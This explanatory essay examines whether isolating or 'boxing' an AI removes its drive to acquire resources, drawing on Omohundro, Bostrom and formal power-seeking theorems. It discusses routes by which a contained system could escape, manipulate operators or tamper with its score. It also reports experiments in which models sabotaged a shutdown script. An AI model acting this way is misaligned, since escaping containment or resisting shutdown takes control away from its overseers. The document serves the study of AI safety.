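# Does isolating an AI system remove its drive to acquire resources?

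## Instrumental drives, isolation, and the claim that one removes the other

An instrumental drive is a tendency to pursue something, such as resources or survival, because it helps achieve a further goal. A system's final goal is the one it pursues for its own sake, such as winning chess games or getting a high score on a task. In 2008 the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently capable goal-seeking AI system would develop the same few instrumental drives, whatever its final goal, and that some of these drives would make it dangerous. One common reply is that isolating the system would remove its drive to acquire resources, because it could not reach any money, computers or machinery outside its enclosure. Whether this is right depends on what the drive consists of and what counts as isolation.

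### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2007), *The Basic AI Drives*, published in a conference volume the following year, argues against the idea that AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless. His recurring example is a chess-playing robot. In a March 2008 talk on the paper, he defines an intelligent system as one that tries to achieve a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*, transcript). His argument applies however engineers build the system, whether from neural networks or theorem provers.

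Suppose the robot has a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and suppose the rule counts only games won against good opponents. The harm comes from the designers leaving out a penalty for theft or injury, not from any malice in the rule. Without that penalty, any act that adds to the expected number of wins ranks above any act that does not.

Omohundro derives the drives from this one at a time, starting with self-improvement. A faster search algorithm would help the robot in every future game, so changes to its own software are among the most valuable actions open to it. They are also among the riskiest, because a careless change could alter its goal and misdirect all its later play. Omohundro therefore expects such systems to model themselves closely before changing anything, and to write out their goals explicitly as utility functions. He relies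 on a theorem from economics that an agent that does not act as if it were maximizing some utility function can lose resources and get nothing in return. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never end up better off.

A system with an explicit goal therefore has a reason to protect it. If an engineer tried to make the chess robot play checkers as well, the robot would resist, because playing less chess is a loss by its present goal. Omohundro allows some odd exceptions. For instance, a system in a conflict might add a desire for retribution to its goals and show this to its opponent as a deterrent. The exact wording of the goal also matters. If the goal is a large number in the register that counts wins, the robot can raise the number without playing.

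Self-protection takes the fewest steps to derive. A robot whose goal is to win games can't win any while unplugged, so preventing anyone from unplugging it serves that goal. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew could follow this argument and explain it to friends, while some adults in his audiences angrily disputed it.

The drive to acquire resources matters most for isolation. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, points out that the robot runs on computing power and would gain from money for chess books and tutors, so it has reason to break into computers and rob banks. The most general resources are space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work), which help with nearly any goal. Where somebody else already holds them, Omohundro expects systems to take them "by trade, manipulation, theft,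 domination, or murder". Trade and manipulation need no physical force, only someone to deal with. He also describes a drive to use resources efficiently, since a better algorithm takes resources to develop once but saves them for as long as the system runs.

He calls all of these drives because they are tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The argument is therefore about default behavior, and it leaves open whether designers could counteract the drives, for example by isolating the system. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro was pessimistic about a similar measure, which was to stop self-improvement by keeping a system away from its own machine code. He predicted that the system would "treat any barriers as problems to solve". But a system that tries to get past a barrier may still fail, and defenders of isolation are betting that some barriers will hold however clever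 the system is.

### Bostrom's restatement

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that achieving certain instrumental goals raises an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and acquiring resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and people file tax returns for instrumental reasons without having what we would normally call a drive to do so.

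*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) describes this thesis as foundational to research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Philosophers still dispute its last step. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power and money would help with many goals but denies that it follows that agents will pursue them, least of all to a catastrophic degree. Money would be useful to him, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The chess robot lacks such scruples only because Omohundro gave it a single goal. The isolation reply does not depend on settling this dispute, because someone can accept everything Omohundro says about a system acting freely in the world and still deny that it holds for one in a sealed room.

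### What isolation restricts

Isolating an AI system means running it so that it can affect things outside a bounded place only through channels its operators allow. The operators are the people who run, question, score or observe it. Writers also use the terms boxing, containment and confinement, which *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) treats as synonyms. The word "isolation" covers quite different kinds of restrictions.

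Isolation most obviously limits the machine's physical reach. The operators give it no network connection, no robot arm and no control over other equipment.

Operators can also restrict the information that goes out, for example by limiting the system to a page of text, one word, or a number between one and ten. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, includes in confinement both a physical barrier and strict control over what crosses it. One rule it lists is that if a confined program calls an untrusted program, the second program must be confined too.

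The tasks operators choose also matter. Two machines in identical rooms with identical output channels can have vastly different effects. If the operators ask one to check a proof and the other to say where a company should build its next factory, a single word from the second may move more money than a hundred pages from the first. This difference is easy to overlook when someone describes a system as boxed, because the physical setup is the same in both cases.

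An oracle is a system whose only permitted action is to answer questions. It has almost no physical reach, but its operators deliberately keep an outgoing channel open because they want its answers. Closing that channel too would make the system safer, but nobody could learn anything from it. In *AI Boxing (Containment)*, an entry on the research website Alignment Forum, Bloom and Multicore list the oracle among the ways of containing an AI and add that even showing people text carries some risk.

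Operators can also limit incoming information, which restricts what the system knows about the outside and may affect what it tries to do there. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* warns that a confined system with access to libraries, the internet or human experts could learn enough to build escape tools that nobody would detect.

### The isolation claim

With these terms in hand, the reply to Omohundro looks like this:

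- **P1.** A system has a drive to acquire resources only because resources help with its final goal.
- **P2.** Resources help with the goal only if the system can obtain them.
- **P3.** An isolated system can obtain no outside resources.
- **Conclusion.** An isolated system has no drive to acquire outside resources.

The argument relies on Omohundro's explanation that AI systems seek resources because resources are useful to them. If that is why the drive exists, anything that removes the usefulness should also remove the drive, without anyone having to train the system to be modest or teach it human values.

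P1 is nearly true by definition, since an instrumental drive is one that exists for the sake of something else. But the word "only" is a problem, because a system might learn a habit of gathering resources in training and keep it where it no longer pays off. The incentive (the fact that, in the system's situation, some act would raise its score) would then be gone, but the disposition (the system's own tendency to act a certain way when it has the chance) would remain. The objection that removing the opportunity does not remove the motive is therefore an objection to P1. Some designers rely on the same premise but change the system's goals instead of its access to resources. They try to build systems whose final goals would not be served by outside resources, so that the incentive disappears even if isolation fails.

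Confining an AI's goal to the box is not enough to remove its drive to acquire resources. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that cares only about one small volume of space. It would still have reason to collect resources from everywhere else, so that it could build computers to work out better uses of that volume and defences to guard it. A modest goal is not enough either. An agent that set out to make 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to keep checking its count, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it cared about to do so.

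P2 is the strongest of the three premises, and Bostrom concedes a good part of it. He writes that agents without the technology to acquire resources easily may often find the attempt not worth the effort, and that a latecomer to a universe others have already divided up may have nothing left to colonize. His thesis covers "a wide range of situations", not all of them. In the forum post *Toy model convergent instrumental goals*, more agents converge on the same instrumental behaviour when their surroundings are richer and more competitive. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that convergence results are a better guide to the behaviour of agents with a chance at absolute or near-absolute power, which a well-sealed system presumably lacks. Formal models of resource-seeking specify exactly how the incentive depends on what an agent can reach. The only word in P2 that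 needs care is "can", because a system chooses by what it expects, and a small chance of obtaining something very useful may be enough to create an incentive.

The argument depends mostly on P3, and most of the objections are to that premise. One group of objections is that the system might reach outside resources without anyone's help, through flaws in the enclosure or through hardware its builders never meant for communication. Another is that it might reach them through its operators, who have money, computers, network access and colleagues, and who read what the system writes. If an answer can change what an operator does, then outside resources are within the system's reach in the relevant sense, even if the enclosure has no flaws. How serious this objection is depends partly on evidence about how often AI systems persuade people.

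Even if all three premises are true, they support a narrower conclusion than people tend to assume. They show that isolation removes the drive to acquire outside resources, but not that it removes instrumental drives in general. The system would still have a drive to use the processors and memory inside the box efficiently, and to improve the software that runs there. It would also still have a drive to protect itself, because an operator can switch off an isolated machine as easily as a connected one, and a machine that is off can't achieve its goals.

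### Who has argued for it

The isolation claim is better described as a common line of reasoning than as any one author's thesis. Bloom and Multicore record a general version, in which people often propose that a physically isolated and restricted AI "will be harmless even if it is an unfriendly artificial intelligence". But an AI that is harmless because it is confined may still have a drive to acquire resources. Bloom and Multicore do not endorse the proposal, and they think it unlikely that a box would hold a highly capable system for long.

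The philosopher David Chalmers defended a related view in a talk that the blog post *The leakproof singularity* (2009) describes. He proposed creating advanced AI inside simulated worlds that humans would build and monitor, and thought this was the safest route because people could control the effects. He too was talking about containing effects, and he later wrote that a superintelligence that wanted to escape from a virtual world would almost certainly do so. More recently, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) takes a related position, that an AI system is dangerous in the relevant way only if it combines intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the scope it has to act on the world. Limiting affordances is then one way to remove the danger, but it can leave the goal-directedness unchanged.

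The forum post *An AI-in-a-box success model* comes closer to a claim about incentives. It argues that a boxed system has little power, so malicious plans would mostly waste computation that it could use to earn reward. The post applies this to a myopic system, one that cares only about reward in the current episode (a bounded period of interaction, after which the reward for that period is fixed). The argument depends heavily on myopia, because a system with a longer view might find such plans worth the computation.

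The most direct attack on Omohundro comes from a research project at Utrecht University. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) argues that a program's goal has meaning only relative to its search space, the set of possibilities its designers defined for it to look through. A chess program looks through chess positions, and robbing a bank is not one, so the program cannot arrive at it, however much computing power it has. On this view, talk of such a program stepping outside the game "makes no sense".

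The Utrecht argument is easy to confuse with P1 to P3, but it is a different argument. The isolation claim is that the system cannot reach the outside world, while the Utrecht argument is that the system's search does not include the outside world. A chess engine on a laptop with an internet connection can reach the outside world, but its search covers only chess. A planner in a bunker may be unable to reach the outside world but still include it in its search, if it has read an encyclopedia.

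For chess engines the Utrecht argument seems right, and Omohundro invites it with his choice of example. It also has support from a writer more worried about AI. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that may not hold for a particular system. Its example is a system that plans strategically to send electricity only to town A but never considers plans that involve seeking power, even if they would be useful.

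But the Utrecht post also concedes that designers who give a chess program a search space extending beyond chess should expect the tactics Omohundro described, and that people who teach chess to a military drone should not be surprised when it kills its opponent. The post treats this as designers getting what they asked for. That may be a fair way to assign blame, but many useful systems now have a search space that extends beyond their task. A language model trained on a large share of what people have written has learned about banks, passwords, engineers and off switches whether or not its task mentions them. The forum discussion *How (and why) would an AI develop a desire to escape* gives a simple version of the worry, in which a question-answering system that examines everything relevant to its question may examine escape as well, with no prior wish to get out. A system with finite computing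 power examines only some of the possibilities, so it may not consider escape at all.

The term "search space" also conflates the actions a system can take with the consequences it can predict. A chess engine chooses moves and predicts positions, so both are limited to the game. An oracle's designers may strictly limit its actions to strings of text, but its predictions about each string can still include what the operator will do after reading it.

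## Why a resource that cannot be reached gives no reason to act

The isolation claim looks strongest in an idealized case, where the enclosure has no gaps and nobody reads what the system writes. Two mathematical models of resource-seeking can describe this case exactly, and the claim is true in both. The models can also be used to measure how much the system would gain if it could get out, and isolation does not reduce that gain.

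### A universe made of regions

Omohundro argued for the resource drive in words. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) put his argument into a model simple enough to prove theorems about. The model's universe has a finite number of regions, each in one of a finite number of states. At each time step, the agent picks an action for every region, and a fixed rule determines each region's next state from its current state and the action chosen for it.

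The agent also holds a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions. The actions it can take in a region depend on the resources it has put there, and each action returns fewer resources than went in, the same amount, or more. The agent can always halt, which requires no resources. Almost anything can count as a resource, including energy, matter, or a technology that turns some resources into others. "Seizing" resources means taking any action that enlarges the pool, so both theft and accepting a gift count.

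The agent's utility function depends only on the final state of the universe. It gives a number to the state of each region and adds up the numbers. A strategy is a full sequence of actions and allocations, and the agent follows whichever possible strategy leads to the highest total. If every state of some region gets the same number, the agent is indifferent to that region and has no reason to act there except to collect resources for use elsewhere.

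Some writers had argued that a powerful agent with no interest in humans would leave them alone, because there is so much matter and energy elsewhere. To test this, Benson-Tilsen and Soares define two kinds of behavior within a region. A null action returns no more than the agent put in. A cheap lunch is a strategy that returns everything the agent puts in and, at some step, yields something more. Their example is building solar panels, which takes a lot of energy at first and later returns more than it took. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that requires no resources.

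Their Theorem 1 covers a cheap lunch in a region the agent is indifferent to. If the lunch borrows only resources that the agent's best strategy leaves idle, the agent loses nothing by taking it, so at least one of its optimal strategies includes a non-null action in that region. The theorem doesn't show that the agent will choose such a strategy.

### When seizing resources becomes the only optimal choice

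Theorem 2 supplies the missing reason. Pick a region to which the agent is indifferent, and let u be the highest total it can reach in all the other regions without getting anything from this one. Now suppose that there is a cheap lunch in the region, and a plan for the rest of the universe, such that:

1. the cheap lunch borrows only resources that the plan leaves idle;
2. the cheap lunch yields the extra resources that the plan requires, by the time it requires them;
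3. the plan leads to a total higher than u.

Then every optimal strategy includes at least one non-null action in the region. Even though the agent cares nothing about the region, any strategy that takes no resources from it is worse than one that takes some.

Suppose the agent follows the cheap lunch in the region it is indifferent to and the plan everywhere else. It has the resources to do both, because the lunch uses only idle resources and supplies whatever the plan lacks. Its total is then above u plus the fixed number it assigns to that region. Any strategy that uses only null actions in the region brings nothing out of it, so the agent could do everything it does elsewhere without the region's help. The total for such a strategy is therefore at most u plus the same fixed number, so the strategy can't be optimal.

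Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares about the region, but only up to some limit. If the difference between the best and worst states of the region is worth at most D to the agent, the plan has to beat u by more than D. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that the mathematics is not difficult. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds that the result is not especially informative either, since nobody expected an agent that cares nothing for humanity to treat people well. But the proof's simplicity helps in assessing the isolation claim, because it is easy to see which part of the proof isolation removes.

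### Sealing the region

Suppose the agent can take only null actions in the outside region, whatever state the region is in and whatever resources the agent holds. A cheap lunch must contain at least one non-null action, so the outside region offers no cheap lunches, and Theorem 2 does not apply.

The fact that the theorem doesn't apply is not enough to prove the isolation claim, but the second half of the theorem's proof still works and shows that the claim is correct within the model. Every strategy now uses only null actions outside, so no strategy can bring in a total above u, and the agent can reach u by leaving the outside alone. This holds for every utility function that is indifferent to the outside, however much the agent could have done with the resources there.

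The argument from isolation also differs from the one about abundance. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that anyone who expects a machine to ignore humans has to show that the resources in the human region are not worth the effort of acquiring them. They find this implausible, because sunlight alone brings each square meter of land about ten million joules a day. A defender of isolation can accept that figure and still argue that an isolated system has no reason to pursue those resources, because no amount of effort would obtain them, however valuable they are.

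The agent in the model has no reason to act on the outside, but it may have no reason to refrain either. If a null action uses no resources, strategies with and without it are equally good, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't specify which of several optimal strategies their agent picks. A sealed system might therefore push at its walls simply because doing so uses no resources.

"Null" refers to resources, not effects, so a null action can still change the state of the region where the agent takes it. An agent that wants something to be true of the outside world could therefore have good reason to act there even if it gets nothing back. Full isolation has to block these effects too, although the claim about the drive to acquire resources doesn't depend on blocking them.

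The condition "whatever the agent holds" is the easiest to overlook. The isolation claim holds only if outside actions stay null no matter what the agent collects or builds inside. To represent space travel, Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the agent only ineffective actions in a distant region until it obtains and uses the resources for the journey. At the start, the agent can no more affect a distant planet than a sealed region, but it can gain access to the planet, so it has an instrumental reason to collect whatever the journey requires. An enclosure with a key hidden somewhere inside is like the distant planet, because the agent has a reason to look for the key.

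### What outside access would be worth

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate their theorems with a toy model called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. At each step, the agent can burn one bit in each region, which permanently turns a 0 or a 1 into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also use one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its score is the number of 1s at the end, with each region's count weighted by how much the agent values that region.

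Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that if a region has a weight of zero, and the other regions together contain at least as many 0s as that region has bits, then every optimal strategy burns all or all but one of the region's bits. The agent is indifferent to the region itself, and burns its bits to turn 0s into 1s elsewhere.

This example uses the same rules as the paper, but its numbers are made up for illustration. Suppose the region the agent values contains eight bits, four 1s and four 0s, and each bit that ends as a 1 earns one point. The outside region has a weight of zero and contains at least four bits that are not yet X.

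With access to the outside, the agent burns four bits there and uses the energy to flip its four 0s. It ends with eight 1s and a score of 8, the highest possible.

If the outside is sealed, the agent has to burn its own bits for energy. Its best strategy is to burn two of the 0s and flip the other two, for a score of 6. To see why, suppose it burns b bits. At most 8 − b bits can then be 1s, so its score can't exceed 8 − b. It also has energy for at most b flips, so its score can't exceed 4 + b. The first limit falls as b grows and the second rises, and they meet at b = 2, where both are 6.

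All three conditions of Theorem 2 hold when the outside is open. Burning four outside bits is a free lunch, so it uses no resources that the agent needs elsewhere. It also yields the four units of energy that the plan requires, and the plan's score of 8 exceeds u, which is 6.

Outside access is worth the 2-point difference to this agent. Isolation removes the action that would collect those points, but it doesn't change the value of collecting them. The scoring rule and the number of bits outside stay the same, so the agent would still turn four of those bits into 2 extra points if it could.

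Small leaks affect the system's best score unevenly. With one reachable outside bit, the best score is still 6. It rises to 7 with two bits, stays at 7 with three, and rises to 8 with four. An engineer who found that a tiny leak gave the system no advantage would therefore learn little about a slightly larger one.

A designer could instead change what the agent values. Suppose that the outside region consists of exactly four 1s, and that the agent gives each of them more than half a point. If it burned all four, it would lose more than 2 points and gain only 2, so it would leave them alone even if it could reach them. This is a case of Theorem 3. Unlike isolation, it removes the net gain from taking outside resources, which is also the aim of designs that make outside influence worthless to the system. It works here only because the outside bits are already as the agent wants them. Benson-Tilsen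 and Soares show that, in general, an agent that gives a region any positive weight leaves at most one 0 there, and burns or flips the rest. Thorstad objects that designers choose the weights, and could give a large one to the region where humans live. But an agent with that weight would still rearrange the region to suit its own idea of a good state.

The 2 points matter most when the agent is unsure whether the outside is closed. The Bit Universe has no chance events, but suppose we add an action that opens the outside region with probability p. If trying it uses no energy, the agent's expected score is 6 + 2p, which is higher than 6 for any p above zero. If trying it uses one unit of energy, the agent has to burn one of its own 0s. It then ends with 7 if the attempt works and 5 if it fails, so trying raises its expected score only if p is more than one half. When attempts use no energy,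 a seal that holds 999 times in 1,000 still leaves a small incentive to try, and only a perfect seal removes it.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* proves something similar without regions or bits. It describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries the agent can bring about, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does, no agent that maximizes expected utility prefers the position with the smaller set. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, any such agent that is not indifferent between all outcomes strictly prefers the larger set, and will accept some risk of a bad outcome to get it. How much risk it will accept depends on what it wants and how much the larger set adds. The paper suggests that money, energy and computing power might widen the set in this way, but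 notes that this involves a good deal of idealization.

### Counting the states an agent can reach

Benson-Tilsen and Soares study what an agent with a given utility function would do, whereas Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask which actions are optimal for most goals. Turner and colleagues use a Markov decision process, which can be drawn as a diagram of states with arrows showing where each action leads. A reward function assigns each state a number, which the agent collects on each visit, and a discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much discounted reward as possible.

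They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there, and write it in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions, of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next, so it doesn't reflect control over the future. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

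For example, suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A system that has shut down stays in one state forever and gets the same reward at every step, so its reward per step averages 1/2. If a system can either stay in its current state or move to a second state and stay there, it can choose the larger of two random rewards. The larger one averages 2/3, so the POWER of the current state is 2/3. With a free choice among n states, the POWER is n/(n + 1).

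In Turner and colleagues' main diagram, an agent can shut down, enter a room on the left, or enter a room on the right that offers more options. It can't come back from any of these. They prove that going right, compared with going left, is optimal for most reward functions. "Most" here means that if you take any reward function and list all the ways of reassigning its numbers to different states, at least as many of these versions make going right optimal as make going left optimal.

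They also show that most reward functions favor avoiding shutdown if only long-run average reward counts. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the guaranteed share of versions in this diagram from half to three-quarters. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the results to many non-optimal decision procedures and shows that the tendency gets stronger as more power is at stake.

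The results are not true by definition, because a more powerful position can be a detour for most goals. In another of their small diagrams, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going northeast to one with 2/3, yet northeast is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions. The outside of an enclosure could likewise offer more options in total but a slower route to the system's goal.

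### Removing the arrows

In this framework, isolating a system means deleting the arrows that lead out of the enclosure. A simpler diagram than Turner's illustrates the effect. The agent chooses one of nine states, moves there from its starting state, and stays. One of the nine is shutdown, two are inside the enclosure, and six are outside. Rewards are random and independent, as before.

| | Arrows to the outside | No arrows to the outside |
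|---|---|---|
| Best reachable state is outside | 6 times in 9 | never |
| Best reachable state is inside | 2 times in 9 | 2 times in 3 |
| Best reachable state is shutdown | 1 time in 9 | 1 time in 3 |
| POWER of the starting state | 9/10 | 3/4 |

With the arrows in place, leaving is the best choice for two-thirds of goals. If there were sixty outside states instead of six, it would be the best choice for about 95%. Without the arrows, it isn't the best choice for any goal, because the agent can't leave. Turner and colleagues rely on the same condition when they write that agents maximizing average reward would generally prevent people from deactivating them, "if physically possible". Their example of someone with little power is a person under physical restraint.

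In the last column, two-thirds of goals still favor avoiding shutdown, because the two states inside still give the agent a reason to stay running. Sealing the agent in doesn't change the rewards of the outside states, so the highest reward is still outside in six cases out of nine. On average, the sealed agent gets 0.15 less per step than it would with the arrows in place, which corresponds to the 2 missing points in the Bit Universe.

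Thorstad objects to treating such counts as predictions. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large closed network of states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favor entering it and never leaving. If agents would actually do this, making them harmless is easy. If they wouldn't, because a sophisticated agent would notice that all of these states are much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict whether an agent will avoid shutdown. He also doubts that we can learn much about a real agent by reassigning its rewards. Most ways of shuffling a decent person's values would produce a criminal, but it doesn't follow that the person only narrowly avoided becoming one.

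These seem like good reasons not to read "most reward functions" as "most AI systems that people will build". But they don't weaken the isolation claim, which doesn't depend on counting reward functions. If no arrows lead out, no goal makes leaving the best action, however common the goal is and however the system acquired it.

*MDPs are not subjective* argues that the agent's implementation and the dynamics of its task determine the diagram, so one can't produce whatever tendency one wants by redrawing a single state as a million states that merely look alike. Unplugging a network cable therefore changes the diagram. If a designer draws a sealed box around a system that still has a working connection, the diagram is wrong.

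### What both models assume

Both models rest on special assumptions about the agent's goals and surroundings, such as utilities that add up across regions or rewards that add up over time. The isolation claim depends little on these assumptions and more on how the models treat the agent's knowledge, other people and the boundary.

The argument assumes that the agent knows what it can reach. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their assumptions make the agent more or less omniscient. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that many real tasks hide part of the situation from the agent. In an appendix, they consider an agent with limited knowledge. They point out that there is a policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. Their example has five end states, two of which the agent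 can reach only by finding particular actions among an astronomical number of others. Until it finds those actions, it is choosing among three states, which gives a POWER of 3/4 with random rewards like those above. Once it finds them, it can choose among all five, and its POWER is 5/6.

An isolated system can't use a gap in its isolation that it hasn't discovered, though it may discover the gap later. It can also have a reason to try to get through a gap that doesn't exist, if it believes there is one. The sealed agent in the Bit Universe leaves the outside alone because the outside is closed and the agent knows it.

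Neither model includes a person who makes choices in response to the agent. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's universe, humans are part of the state of a region, which changes by a fixed rule. Turner's diagrams contain a single agent. This omission matters a great deal for an oracle. If its states are only the text it has written so far, then events in the world can't change what it can write next, and goals in general don't favor one string over another. If the states also include what happens after somebody reads the text, then one answer may lead to many more possible states than another, because the oracle can affect the world outside its enclosure through the operator.

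Finally, the model assumes that the boundary is complete. Regions in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model affect each other only through the resources in the agent's pool, and the agent itself is separate from the universe, so it doesn't run on hardware in any of the regions. They call the independence of regions "not entirely realistic", because physics has no built-in borders. To rule out non-null actions in a region the agent is indifferent to, they write, someone would at the least have to check that no strategy there is a cheap lunch the agent could fit into its plans. The builders of a real enclosure would have to show that every outside action is null, which a model can simply assume, and they would have to show it even for actions that none of them has thought of.

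## What an isolated system can reach without anyone's help

Sealing a system removes its reason to pursue outside resources, but most of Omohundro's drives can still operate within the machine it runs on. The sealed agent in the Bit Universe, for example, still burned two of its own bits to flip two others. Unlike the enclosures in the models, real ones have to be built by people, and in 2025 and 2026 several AI developers discovered that theirs were not sealed.

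### The drives, one at a time

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use "resources" in a broad sense, which on a computer includes running time, memory and a share of the processor. The stored record of the system's score also matters, especially if the system's goal is a high score. For each drive that Omohundro describes, the table lists what the system can act on inside the enclosure and what only the outside could supply.

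| Drive | Inside the enclosure | Only from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring resources | Running time, memory, processor share | Money, more machines, materials |
| Self-protection | The program that shuts the system down | A copy on another machine |
| Preserving the goal | The files that store the goal | Control over people who might retrain the system |
| Protecting the measure of success | The stored score and the program that computes it | Nothing, if scoring happens inside |
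| Efficiency | The use of the memory and time it already has | Nothing |
| Self-improvement | Its own code and methods | New data, faster hardware |

The drive to acquire resources is the only drive that isolation cuts off from most of what it could act on. A system that shares its machine with other programs can still take memory and processor time from them. Efficiency may matter more to an isolated system than to one with outside access, because a system that can't buy more memory has to make better use of what it has.

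Isolation may also give a system more reason to protect itself. A system with access to other computers could keep a copy of itself on one of them, and would then lose little if somebody switched off the original. An isolated system is easier to switch off, and because it has only one machine, a shutdown ends everything it could do for its goal.

An isolated system can have an incentive to protect its score or to tamper with it, since neither incentive depends on anything outside. Omohundro expects most systems to protect their measure of success from corruption, because a false reading would misdirect them. But a system whose goal is the recorded number itself, like the chess robot with its register of wins, has reason to tamper with that number, and designers of isolated environments have to guard against this.

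This assumes the system can act on its own machine. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how to interrupt AI agents and govern their use, points out that a model's output becomes an action only through the program that runs the model. A language model that only produces text for someone to read can't delete a file, even one on the same disk. But many current systems are agents, whose surrounding program carries out the commands they write. Operators who want to limit an agent's drives must therefore decide what it may change inside the enclosure, as well as what may leave it.

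### Models that interfered with their own shutdown

Self-protection is the drive that researchers have tested most directly in closed environments. The best-known experiments come from Palisade Research, which studies dangerous capabilities and behavior in AI systems. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) calls them the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far, but doubts that they show much about catastrophic risk.

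Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of math problems and a command for fetching each new one. Partway through, each model was told that its next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it got around the script and answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. The script was on the machine the models were using, so cutting off the network would have made no difference.

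The researchers then told the models to comply with shutdown requests. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When they added that the model should allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its resistance dropped to 2% when they told it that the shutdown instruction took priority over all others.

*The Law of Stop* also reports that models resisted more when the researchers moved the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. This might explain why Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives quite different figures for Grok 4, with resistance rising from 93% to 97% under stricter instructions.

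Researchers at Google DeepMind replied in 2025 that the models were probably confused about what the user wanted. In the experiment behind Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the user tells the model to keep fetching math problems until it receives the message "Done", and then to submit all its answers. On the third fetch, the model learns that the next one will shut it down. If it obeys, it can't submit anything, so the two instructions conflict. The researchers ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

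| What the user told the model | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and you must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before all other instructions, and here is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and you will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Nothing about shutdown, which comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

The 7% in the first row is the share of runs in which Gemini complied immediately. Google DeepMind counted all other runs as failures, including those where Gemini submitted answers early or looked at the files, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so the other 93% is not a sabotage rate. But some of the failures in the second row were attempts to disable the script, even though the user had told the model to comply. The two versions with the clearest instructions also eliminated resistance in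 o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each.

The model's written reasoning supports the researchers' explanation. Whenever Gemini failed to comply after the advance warning, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or save its progress. In 89% of those runs, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. The researchers conclude that the experiment shows a risk of accidents from unclear instructions, and that it is too noisy to measure any mild preference for survival. They don't claim their wording would work in other environments. Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than the researchers', even in Google DeepMind's version of the test.

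In the discussion below the post, a commenter objected that this was still instrumental reasoning, because the model notices that shutdown would prevent it from finishing but gives more weight to an explicit instruction if it has one. In reply, one of the researchers distinguished a general tendency toward self-preservation from a narrow form of the drive, in which a model resists shutdown because it would stop the task it has been given. He thought the narrow form and ordinary instruction-following were enough to explain the results. The commenter answered that the narrow form, repeated across many tasks, is what instrumental convergence has always meant.

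The commenter seems right about this, at least for Omohundro's version of the argument. His chess robot resists being unplugged because it has games left to win, and he never assumed a separate desire to survive. The last row of the table fits his account well, since the models stopped resisting once they had nothing left to finish. It also supports P1, the premise that a drive exists only because it serves a goal. But the same result counts against using isolation to remove a system's drive to protect itself, because an isolated system with an unfinished task has the same reason to resist. An explicit instruction removed the resistance, and giving such an instruction is one way of counteracting a drive.

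Thorstad's other criticisms limit what this evidence can show. The experiment used only one kind of task, and continuing it would harm nobody. Grok 4 also accounted for most of the trouble that remained after the instructions were made clearer.

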